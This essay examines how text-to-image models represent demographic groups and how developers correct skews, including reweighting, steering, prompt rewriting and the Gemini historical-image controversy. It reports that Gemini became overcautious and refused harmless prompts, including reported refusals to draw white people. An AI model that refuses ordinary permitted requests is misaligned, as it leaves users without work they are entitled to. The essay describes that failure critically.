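Categories that suit one country may mean little in another. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, point out that people in many cultures don't tell social groups apart by skin tone. They held workshops with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. A Kashmiri participant said that adding women in hijabs might count as diversity in a rich Western country, but that Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. She also wanted to see non-Muslim women and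 Muslim women without hijabs.

### Combinations of characteristics

A generator can balance gender and race separately and still leave people out. Suppose that half of the people in 100 pictures are women and half are Black, but every woman is white and every man is Black. An audit that reports the two characteristics one at a time will find no error, although the pictures contain no Black women and no white men. The alignment error that Nizam and Davis use would be zero for gender and zero for race. Measured over the four combinations, with a target of 25% for each, it would be

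(0.50 − 0.25)² + (0.50 − 0.25)² + (0 − 0.25)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.25

Checking combinations becomes impractical as the list of characteristics grows. Two genders, seven racial categories and three age bands make 42 combinations, and four pictures can show at most four of them. If a generator chose among all 42 with equal odds, a batch of 50 pictures would miss about 13 on average, and it would take about 180 pictures to show every combination. Adding whether the person is visibly disabled doubles the number to 84.

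A developer can still balance combinations of characteristics across all its users, even if no single user sees the full range. That requires large audits, and Smith and colleagues report that automated studies of combinations usually cover only gender and race. It may be more practical to monitor a short list of combinations that a system is likely to neglect, such as older Black women. The developer can choose these combinations by the same criteria it uses to choose individual characteristics.

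### Correcting one characteristic can worsen another

Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, tested how often a correction has side effects. For 26 occupations, they used an existing method, ITI-GEN, to correct eight characteristics separately in Stable Diffusion 1.4: gender, age, ethnicity, disability, body type, clothing, emotion and surroundings. Most corrections reduced the skew they were aimed at, but in more than 29% of cases another characteristic moved further from its target.

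The researchers then built a tool to predict these effects through counterfactuals, which are versions of a prompt that differ in one stated characteristic. For athletes, it generates pictures from prompts that name different ethnicities, pools them in equal numbers and counts the men and women. The score for a side effect is

S = w₀ − w₁

where w₀ is the distance between the original gender mix and its target, and w₁ is the distance after the pooling. Each distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 when everyone falls into one category. A negative score means that the side effect made things worse. When the tool made athletes more ethnically varied, the score for gender was −0.40, because the model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. With a target of equal shares, a fall in women's share from 40% to 20% would produce that score.

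Some side effects are helpful. When the tool varied librarians' clothes, their expressions also became more varied, with a score of 0.31, because the model drew informally dressed librarians as happier. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results when the researchers applied ITI-GEN, so they are useful but far from exact. They also depend on software that labels each picture, and the scores shifted by about 10% when the researchers deliberately changed 5% of the labels.

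Whether a side effect counts as harmful depends on the target. The researchers collected 48 real photographs of computer programmers and used them as the target instead of equal shares. With the image generator Kandinsky, the score for how correcting clothing affected clothing itself then fell from +0.88 to −0.79. The programmers in the photographs mostly dressed informally, so an even mix of formal and informal clothes now counted as an error.

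Shukla and colleagues also built a correction method in which users weight each characteristic and the system keeps correcting until the weighted average distance falls below 0.35. The average ended at 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. But the average can fall even when one characteristic becomes more skewed. Suppose a user weights gender and age equally, and a correction reduces the distance for gender from 0.6 to 0.1 but increases the distance for age from 0.2 to 0.5. The average falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the system stops, although the ages have become much more skewed. The method can alert users to such trade-offs, and they then have to decide whether the gain is worth the loss.

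Newer models also associate disability with age and race. Lichtenberg and colleagues compared images generated from prompts for "disabled" people with images from prompts that mentioned no disability. Old white women were 11.4 times as common in the first group, while young white women were about a third as common. A developer who added the word "disabled" to some prompts for office workers would probably also make the workers shown older and whiter. Another AI model estimated age and race in the study, and no disabled people checked the images.

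### What people object to in pictures of themselves

People also care about how images portray them, which counting faces doesn't measure. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a study in which people with various disabilities assessed generated images. The participants found that the images often showed disabled people as sad or lonely wheelchair users, and that the equipment was sometimes more visible than the person. OpenAI had noticed a similar pattern in DALL-E 3, which often drew blind people with covered eyes and deaf people with covered ears. Raising the share of disabled people without changing these depictions would produce more of the images that people object to.

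Caste is an even clearer case, because a developer cannot balance it by adjusting faces. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 16 Indian names, some of which suggest a high or low caste, and asked for scenes such as eating, studying, working and worship. In one picture, a woman with an upper-caste name smiled on a clean street with flowers. A person with a lower-caste name held a broom on a dirty street. When two people prayed together, the model tended to show the upper-caste person leading. Hindu gods and symbols also appeared unprompted in homes, schools and workplaces.

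The researchers interpreted the 1,536 pictures themselves and did not survey the people depicted, so their study can't show how common each pattern is or how many Indians would object. Still, showing both castes equally often would not help if one were always shown holding a broom. Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, found that Stable Diffusion presented high-caste people as typical Indians and placed Dalits, whom the caste system has treated as untouchable, in rural areas and at protests. Collecting caste data to correct these problems is also risky because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, others could use the data to discriminate.

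Participants in Qadri and colleagues' workshops objected that some pictures got landmarks wrong or left out familiar things such as Sri Lanka's beaches and railway stations. Other pictures mixed details that don't belong together, such as Chinese lanterns at a Sri Lankan new year celebration. In pictures of Pakistan, nearly every man had a beard, and one participant said the country looked as it had in the 1970s. Each bearded man was plausible, but the repetition suggested a Western stereotype.

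The appropriate share is not yet a practical question for communities that a model can't depict accurately. In the workshops that *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes, a participant from a cultural minority could not get a suitable picture even with an exact description. The study recommends that a model indicate when it can't depict something, such as the Somali flatbread canjeero, instead of substituting a similar bread from another culture.

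*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt to turn such preferences into an automatic test. The researchers worked with a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments and with organisations for people with dwarfism in Kenya and the United States. Each community had already assembled 400 photographs that showed how it wished to appear. The Kenyan blind community wanted pictures of blind students and professionals, partly to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless because few jobs are open to them. A leader from each community then rated generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a separate model on each leader's ratings.

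They compared the models' rankings of new images with the leaders' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The trained models scored 0.22 for the Kenyan blind community, 0.35 for Kenyans with dwarfism and 0.50 for Americans with dwarfism. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image fits its prompt, scored between 0.02 and 0.13. It may even favour stereotypes, since Lichtenberg and colleagues found that it gave its highest scores to groups of images with wheelchairs and blindfolds. As filters, the trained models let through 20–50% of the images that the leaders had rated poor and 69–90% of those they had rated good. However, each community's ratings came from only one leader, and the trained models' advantage over the best existing measure was too small to be statistically certain.

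A single rating can also hide disagreement within a community. In Qadri and colleagues' workshop in Pakistan, some participants disliked that the pictures showed women only in traditional clothes, because it made the country look backward. Another participant replied that most women do dress that way and that pictures should not replace them with a small minority. The first group suggested as a compromise that one picture in four could show a woman in modern dress.

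## Where and how a correction is made

A developer that wants half of the engineers in its model's pictures to be women could add photographs of female engineers to the training data, or train the finished model further. It could also steer each picture towards showing a woman or a man as the model generates it, add a word such as "female" to some users' prompts, or ask users whom they want to see. These methods might all produce similar pictures, but they differ in cost, who can notice the correction, and whether a user can reverse it.

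| Form of correction | Who can see it | How a user can undo it | Main cost | Value choice it carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting or reweighting data | The developer's staff | Only by stating the trait in the prompt | Training the model again | Which collection of images has the right mix |
| Fine-tuning | The developer's staff | By stating the trait, or by running the original model if it is public | Further training | Which examples or ratings the model learns from |
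| Steering during generation | Whoever runs the model | By switching it off, for people who run the model themselves | More computing for each picture, and sometimes lower quality | How likely each group is, and how hard to push |
| Rewriting the prompt | Anyone who can read the new prompt | Usually by stating the trait | Delay and changes of meaning | Which prompts to change and what to add |
| Asking or informing the user | The user | By choosing differently | The user's time | Which options to offer, and what happens if the user ignores them |

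### Selecting and reweighting the training data

In 2022 OpenAI had to correct a skew in its training data that its own filtering had made worse. Before training DALL-E 2, it removed violent and sexual images from a collection of hundreds of millions. To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, one on the full collection and one on the filtered images. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men.

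OpenAI suggested two causes. The collection may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the software that recognised sexual images may itself have been biased. The company had also set the filter to catch as many bad images as possible, even if that meant many mistakes. The filter removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those images broke none of the company's rules. The word "woman" became 14% less common in the captions, and "man" 6% less common. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of the pair afterwards, so a small change across the whole collection can accompany a large change for a particular prompt.

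OpenAI then changed how much each remaining image counted in training. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each image the weight

w = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

where the two probabilities are the classifier's estimates for that image. If the classifier puts the chance of "unfiltered" at 80%, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI illustrates the idea with a collection of equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining images show cats. The formula gives each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat and the original balance returns. OpenAI kept the classifier fairly crude on purpose, because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the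 filter affected.

With these weights, the frequency of both "man" and "woman" came within about 1% of its original level. The target was therefore the unfiltered collection, which probably showed mostly male CEOs. A company can easily defend undoing a distortion it introduced, and OpenAI treated the biases of the original collection as a separate and harder problem. But a developer who stops there has accepted the demographic mix of images on the web. Reweighting also gives the remaining pictures of women more influence without restoring the variety lost when the filter removed others.

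For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied on narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. The change gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against drawing women. OpenAI had to weigh the representation of women against the risk of training on more unwanted images.

Users can't see any of this in a picture, and they know about the reweighting only because OpenAI published it. Correcting the data is also inflexible. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, point out that each definition of fairness would need its own dataset and its own model, which defeats the purpose of training one large model for many uses.

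### Fine-tuning the finished model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training with a smaller set of examples, or with a score that rewards the desired mix, as in Shen and colleagues' method. The developer doesn't have to start again from the raw data, and the correction can carry over to prompts that nobody anticipated. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, compare the main types of correction and say that fine-tuning has strong effects and needs little manual work. The drawbacks they list are the computing it requires and the need for access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial system don't have. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *Training-Free Bias Mitigation by LLM-Assisted Bias Detection and Latent Variable Guidance*, add that developers must repeat the work whenever society's ideas about bias change.

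In March 2025 OpenAI planned to improve its 4o image generator by including more diverse examples in the later stages of training. The value choice is which examples to include, such as equal numbers of male and female engineers or a mix that matches the workforce. Neither option leaves a rule in the finished model that an outsider could read. An outsider who counts the pictures can detect that the mix has changed, but cannot tell whether the cause was a deliberate correction, a new reward model or an accident.

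### Steering the picture as it forms

Generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates, which makes the picture fit the prompt more closely. Fair Diffusion, the method that Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second push:

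ε = ε₀ + s(ε₁ − ε₀) + γ

Here ε₀ is the estimate without the prompt, ε₁ is the estimate with it, s sets how strongly the picture should follow the prompt, and γ is the extra push. To correct gender, γ points towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the other way round. The program picks the direction at random before it draws each picture. An operator who wants equal shares can set the chance of "female" to 50%, and one who prefers a 70/30 split only has to change that probability. A lookup table lists the prompts that need the correction and the directions to use for them.

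Friedrich and colleagues tested Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations, and counted a mix as fair if women were between 46% and 54% of the people shown. The medians for male-leaning and female-leaning occupations both fell within that range, although results for some jobs still varied. "Dishwasher" was difficult to correct, probably because the word also means a machine. The composition of each picture stayed largely the same. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results.

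A company could run Fair Diffusion on its servers without altering the user's prompt, and the user would see no sign of it. People who run the model themselves can edit the lookup table or switch the correction off. Friedrich and colleagues see this as shifting some control from the few organisations that can afford to train large models back to users.

FairImagen, the method of Fu and colleagues, intervenes just before drawing starts. An encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent its meaning. The researchers took a small set of prompts that mention gender or race, such as "a lady playing computer", and found the directions in which the embeddings of different groups differ. FairImagen removes those directions from the embedding of a new prompt and keeps as much of the rest as it can. This alone can make people look too neutral, such as a man with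 feminine features, so the program adds some of the difference back at random:

E″ = E′ + εδν

E′ is the embedding after the removal, and ν is the average difference between one group's prompts and all the prompts. The program draws δ at random from the values it found among that group's prompts, and ε here is a strength setting that the operator chooses.

Fu and colleagues compared FairImagen with several alternatives on 100 occupations, drawing 12 pictures for each. Higher is better in every column.

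| Method | Gender balance | Match with the prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Adding an instruction such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 0.292 | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Handwritten prompts that state the gender | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.586 |

With two genders, the balance score is twice the smaller gender's share. FairImagen therefore raised that share from an average of about 8% of the pictures to 28%. This result is better than it looks, because even a generator with equal odds would average only about 0.77 on the balance score in batches of 12. FairImagen also lowered image quality by about 6% and the match with the prompt by about 2%. Racial balance rose from 0.193 to 0.389. When the researchers corrected gender and race together, backgrounds and styles became less consistent.

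Stating the gender in the prompt worked better than FairImagen and didn't reduce image quality. But it also produced images of women for "a middle ages blacksmith", the kind of error that led Google to pause Gemini's images of people. FairImagen kept the blacksmith, "the Pope" and "the King of France" mostly male, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that it respects context. Another possible explanation is that its correction is too weak to change very strong associations. If so, FairImagen would also preserve some strong stereotypes that a developer wants to remove.

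### Rewriting the prompt

Fu and colleagues treat handwritten prompts as an upper limit on performance because writing them for every picture takes so much work. A language model can do that work automatically. Sakurai and Sato's method, FairT2I, has one language model list the traits that a prompt leaves open. The program draws a value for each trait from the target distribution, and a second language model works the values into the prompt. The idea rests on a simple formula:

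p(x | y) = Σ p(z | y) p(x | z, y)

Here y is the prompt, x is the picture and z is a trait that the prompt doesn't state. The first factor in the sum is how often the model gives people that trait, and the second is how it draws people who have it. FairT2I replaces the first with the target and leaves the second unchanged. The paper's formal derivation assumes that the picture and the trait are independent once the prompt is fixed. That assumption can't be right, because the trait would then make no difference to the picture, but the working method doesn't depend on it.

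Sakurai and Sato generated 200 images for each of 50 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured the distance from equal shares as the square root of the alignment error that Nizam and Davis use. FairT2I cut the distance for gender from 0.206 to 0.012, which means the larger gender's share fell from about 65% to 51%. These figures appear to pool all the occupations, since chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.04 if each occupation were measured separately. For race, the distance fell from 0.391 to 0.186. Indian and Southeast Asian people remained rare because the language model's list of races omitted them. When a developer uses a language model to write the list, the model's output determines which groups the correction covers.

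FairT2I can also use labour statistics as its target. For CEOs, the gap between women's share of the pictures and their share in the statistics fell from about 26 percentage points to 5. In the same study, Fair Diffusion did not improve the overall gender balance, scoring 0.208. This conflicts with Friedrich and colleagues' results on the same image model. The strength settings may explain the difference, since Fair Diffusion needs careful adjustment.

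On Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 50 prompts on many subjects, FairT2I made the pictures considerably more varied without making them less realistic. Their score for matching the prompt was about 5% lower than at a common setting. Some loss is unsurprising when a program adds details that the user didn't request.

### How OpenAI rewrote prompts for DALL-E

In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified no race or gender. The company made this correction outside the image model, "at the system level", but did not explain how it worked. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

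That number is hard to interpret without a starting point, since an increase from 1% to 12% and one from 8% to 96% would both qualify. It also measures whether people noticed diversity, not whether the pictures matched the world's population, which was the stated target. Users might have found a set with equal numbers of people from every continent just as diverse, even though most of the world's people live in Asia.

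Users soon suspected that OpenAI was changing their prompts. The newsletter article *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a complaint from that month by someone whose storyboard characters changed ethnicity from one picture to the next.

In 2023, OpenAI openly described how it rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3. The company wrote that it had "consciously chosen to portray groups of individuals" more diversely when a prompt did not specify their composition. It acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and go against what the user wanted.

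OpenAI tested six configurations, which differed in the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation) and in whether another language model rewrote the prompt a second time. The scores show how closely each configuration matched OpenAI's idea of ideal behaviour, and are meaningful only relative to one another.

| System prompt | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
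|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Revised | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the configuration that scored 64.0, citing trade-offs between latency (the delay before a picture appears), performance and user experience. The revised instructions in that configuration delivered only about a fifth of the improvement from 60.8 to 77.1. OpenAI had judged, at least at first, that a fuller correction was not worth the extra delay and complexity. This is also a value choice, though it looks like an engineering decision. The scores also depend on OpenAI's view of which prompts should change and how.

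Adding a word to a prompt can change more than the person it describes. In one of OpenAI's examples, describing an old man in a park as "Japanese" also changed the blurred scenery behind him. In another, a woman played the violin next to a guitarist. Calling the guitarist "Asian" made the violinist look Asian too, but calling the guitarist "African" did not make her look African. Early versions also added people where none belonged. In a scene of tiny potato kings, a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles were added as listeners among the potato citizens.

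OpenAI did not publish the proportions it was aiming for. According to Popular AI, the researchers Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben described instructions that Leben had obtained from GPT-4 in December 2023, including a rule to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". If the account is accurate, the target had moved from the world's population to equal shares in less than eighteen months. The rule disappeared from the instructions the following month. Rewriting is easy to change, so a company can replace one target with another overnight, without retraining a model or disclosing the change.

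Rewriting can also hinder users who know exactly what they want. Popular AI describes a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target picture. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 on this task. The study tested rewriting in general, so the figure doesn't show how much of the loss came from words about demographics.

### What ChatGPT lets people see and change in 2026

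OpenAI's *Image generation* page for developers explains that the main language model automatically revises each prompt and returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt", where programmers who build on OpenAI's models can read it. An ordinary user sees the revision only if the product displays it. The page's example prompt asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revision gives the scarf to the otter and makes both animals cute and friendly. The same process could specify a doctor's race or gender when the prompt doesn't.

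The tool's listed options include size, quality, file format and background, but none sets who appears in the pictures or turns the revision off. In ChatGPT itself, users can adjust the chatbot's warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and use of emoji. They can also write custom instructions, which could include a request for equal numbers of women and men.

Users can also state the trait they want. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected its model to comply even if the result was historically inaccurate. This doesn't always work on other systems. Popular AI cites a user of Adobe's Firefly who complained in 2025 of getting unwanted demographic mixtures despite explicit instructions, and Qwen-Image drew only men when Dai and colleagues asked for a woman mover. Stating a trait doesn't switch a correction off, so a researcher who wants a hundred doctors in the model's uncorrected gender mix can't get them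 by specifying each doctor's gender.

OpenAI now publishes less about the demographics of the people its image models draw. In March 2025 it reported their gender, race and skin tone. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, contains such figures or discusses demographic representation. People create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

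### Hidden or disclosed correction

A company might hide a correction to spare users a notice they don't care about, or because it worries that people who know about the correction will work around it. The second reason is hard to defend to users, because the policy then depends on their not knowing what the company does with their requests.

Disclosure also helps people report mistakes. The storyboard maker in 2022 could see only that the characters kept changing. In January 2024, another developer asked DALL-E 3 for a child called Kate cooking with friends, and could read the rewritten prompt, which described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The developer could point to the added words and ask whether ethnicity might be left open, which was a much more useful complaint for the company.

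A rewritten prompt shows what the system did to one picture, but not the demographic mix it is aiming for. If ChatGPT adds "female" to a request for a doctor, the user can't tell whether it does so half or a third of the time. A correction made by fine-tuning adds no words to the prompt for the user to read. To be open about both kinds of correction, a developer therefore has to publish the target mix and the measured mix, and show users any change to their prompts.

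### One default or a menu

The developer could instead let users choose the demographic mix from a menu, which might offer equal shares, shares that match the national workforce, or the model's uncorrected output. This would suit a company that generates thousands of pictures and cares about the overall mix. It makes less sense for someone who needs one picture of a doctor, because a single picture has no mix. That person may only want a different doctor, and could ask for one after seeing the first. Asking users to choose before every picture would also take time from people who are happy with the default.

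Like the system Nizam and Davis built, a menu could also help people exclude others. A developer could offer only a few fixed targets, but this would prevent little, because users can already ask for a white doctor a hundred times. A menu mainly makes excluding people easier and more clearly the user's own decision, which may shift some responsibility to the user.

A single default treats everyone alike and is easier for outsiders to audit, but it can't suit both a hospital in Nairobi and a school in Oslo. For most products, a published default that users can easily override seems better than a hidden rule or a question users must answer. A choice of demographic targets is more useful to large customers, because they produce enough pictures for the proportions to matter.

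## When a correction should apply

When a user asks for a firefighter, the developer decides the firefighter's race and gender, but a user who asks for the founders of the United States is asking for real people, all of them white men. A correction that treats the two requests alike will change the race or gender of historical figures, as happened with Google's Gemini in February 2024.

### Four kinds of request

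| Request | Example | What settles who appears |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "a firefighter" | Nothing in the request, so the developer's target applies |
| Specified | "a white veterinarian" | The user's words |
| Historical | "the US founders" | The historical record |
| Fictional or deliberately counterfactual | "a female pope in the year 2300" | The user's words, or the story if the character comes from one |

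Most requests specify some characteristics and leave others open. "A white veterinarian" specifies race but not gender or age, so a correction can still vary those two. The instructions in *T-DIG* (2026), a project on making sets of generated images more varied, apply the same principle to objects. For the prompt "red chair", the system must not change the chair's colour, but it may change the colour of a table beside it.

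Historical requests are harder because a phrase like "the US founders" specifies neither race nor gender, so the system needs accurate information about who the founders were. It also has to detect when a user wants to depart from the historical record. Someone who types "a Black George Washington" presumably knows that Washington was white and may be planning a satire or a novel, so the user's words should take priority over history, as they did in OpenAI's policy in 2025.

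### The Gemini case

Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of historical figures who could not have existed. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, listed Native American founding fathers, Black and Asian Nazis, and Black women as Roman soldiers. Other users got Vikings of several races and female popes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Portraits of 17th Century Physicists*, Rozado describes asking Gemini for such portraits several times and getting only one that came close to resembling Newton or Galileo.

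Users also complained that Gemini refused to draw white people even when asked. But on 21 February, the journalist Adi Robertson asked it for the Founding Fathers and got groups of almost entirely white men in white wigs, as Robertson reports in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. Either the output varied between attempts, or Google had already begun to change it.

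Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular culture or period, should get exactly what they ask for.

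Google restored images of people in stages. In August 2024 it announced in *New in Gemini* that paying customers could soon generate them with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting in English. According to 9to5Google, the company said it had improved its test sets and its red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. It still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors. Free users got Imagen 3 in October but still couldn't generate people with it, as PetaPixel reported in *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Google later began extending the feature to them, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

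In Balestri's audit of February 2026, a newer Gemini model had the opposite fault, drawing almost only people whom software classed as white. Raghavan had given a dog walker as an example of a request for which users should see a range of people, and on this evidence they no longer did.

### Four readings of the failure

Google says a reasonable correction was applied to requests it was never meant for. Its co-founder Sergey Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing (Fortune, 2024). The images of Nazi soldiers support this account, since it is hard to think of a political aim they would serve. So does the fact that Meta's image generator also produced racially diverse founders, which Baum and Villasenor (2024) mention in *Rendering misrepresentation*. The refusals to draw white people fit less well, because a correction applied too broadly would add variety to those pictures but wouldn't stop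 the system from producing them.

City Journal blames Google's political outlook. It cites a Google paper whose measures of bias, on the magazine's reading, rewarded the model for avoiding stereotypical pictures of whites and men and ignored historical accuracy. Rozado similarly thinks the pictures of physicists reflect the values that prevail in Western societies, and he would let each user set the balance between accuracy and diversity. If City Journal describes the paper correctly, Google was checking for stereotypes but not historical errors, and a team's values can influence which errors it thinks to check for. City Journal's explanation is therefore compatible with Brin's. It does not establish that anyone at Google wanted the model to depict George Washington as Black, and the company disowned the pictures within days.

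Some users called the tool biased against white people, according to Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*. Showing a range of people for "a firefighter" is weak evidence of that, because white people still appear. Refusing "a white veterinarian" while drawing "a Black veterinarian" would be much stronger evidence, because the two requests differ only in race. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded in a memo that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (Fortune, 2024). The public evidence is mostly individual examples, which can't show how often such refusals happened. A tester could find out by sending many pairs of requests that differ only in the race they name and comparing the refusals.

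Some people also objected that the pictures of Nazi soldiers insult the regime's victims. The pictures put people whom the Nazis despised into Nazi uniform and make a racist army look open to everyone. Pictures of a racially mixed group of founders have a milder version of the same fault, because they hide the exclusion and slavery of the founders' time. This objection holds whatever Google intended. It also explains why a Black Nazi soldier seems worse than a female pope, though the two are equally inaccurate.

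The best explanation for the historical pictures is that the correction applied where it shouldn't have, and the refusals are the main evidence for the complaint of discrimination. Google didn't explain in its post how the tuning worked or how often either failure occurred, so outsiders can't tell how much the company's outlook contributed.

### Testing for historical accuracy

Before releasing 4o image generation in March 2025, OpenAI tested the model on prompts for which the company expected no demographic variation, such as "The founding fathers", and counted how often the people shown had the expected characteristics. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and 4o scored 97%. 4o also produced more variety for generic prompts, so its higher score did not come simply from reducing variety everywhere. The evaluation needs both measurements because a generator that drew only white men would score perfectly on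 the founding fathers prompt.

Somebody at OpenAI had to write the test's expected answers. That is easy for the example about the founders, but for another example, "A stereotypical Indian person", the tester has to decide what the stereotype looks like. The test also leaves out periods and events in which the people were demographically mixed, where a system needs the most knowledge.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o proposed the events, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders were present and which was most common. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then generated pictures with DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, with and without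 an added phrase calling for diversity. The added phrases lowered factual accuracy by about 11% on average.

One of the paper's scores for race counts how many of seven racial categories a picture correctly includes or leaves out. DALL-E 3 got 64.9% right without a diversity phrase, or about four and a half categories out of seven, and 56.6% with one of the phrases. Most of the errors were therefore present without the phrase. OpenAI's software was rewriting prompts for DALL-E 3 at the time, so some of those errors may have come from its own correction. When a language model first looked up who had taken part and added this to the prompt, the score rose to 68.6%, which is better than with no diversity phrase. The results for gender are less reliable, because the paper prints identical figures for both image models under one of the phrases, which looks like a copying mistake.

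Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested for too little variety as well as too much. Of their 60 prompts, 20 leave gender and race open, 20 fix the gender and 20 fix the race. They used two measures:

precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that should appear

If a generator shows only men as CEOs, its precision for gender is 1 and its recall is 0.5. If it shows both men and women as popes, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. F1, the usual way of combining precision and recall, is 0.67 in both cases, so a female pope and a missing female CEO count equally in the score. The public reaction to Gemini suggests that many people don't consider these errors equally serious. Adobe's Firefly had the best F1 score of the commercial and open models tested, but was also the most likely to add people who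 didn't belong.

These answers can be disputed too. The benchmark fixes the race of a "roman legionary", although Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and the Near East. It also lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, which is hard to explain. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their way of assigning people to categories is only one of many valid ones.

### Difference awareness

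Language models make similar mistakes in text. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, mention that Claude wrongly said American military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. They call the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to "difference awareness". Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 instead rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups.

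Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One question asks whether a synagogue that is hiring a director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. Another asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. They calculated two scores for each set:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

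contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, and W is the number on which it distinguishes when it should not. A model with A = 600 and W = 200 scores 0.60 and 0.75. Random guessing scores one third on both measures.

The researchers tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at contextual awareness but not at difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness. For example, telling a model to be fair would change its correct answer that women were over-represented in an occupation to an answer that neither gender was. Instructions to notice differences led models to make more distinctions where none was justified. Wang and colleagues doubt that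 any single instruction can tell a model when to distinguish, so one standing instruction about diversity may not be enough to fix an image generator.

By October 2026, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* had reported a more hopeful result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had models decide whether a difference between groups mattered before answering the question. They tested ten models on the four sets of questions that concern values, and this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. But even when the researchers supplied the correct first decision, some models' final answers stayed the same or got worse.

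### A rule for image generators

Corrections that respond to particular words are unreliable. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a group of rich people" in 2024, the rewritten prompt specified a diverse group. When they left out "a group of", it didn't. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. A correction triggered by wording can miss a generic request and be applied to a historical one, because "a group of" can describe Nazi soldiers as well as office workers.

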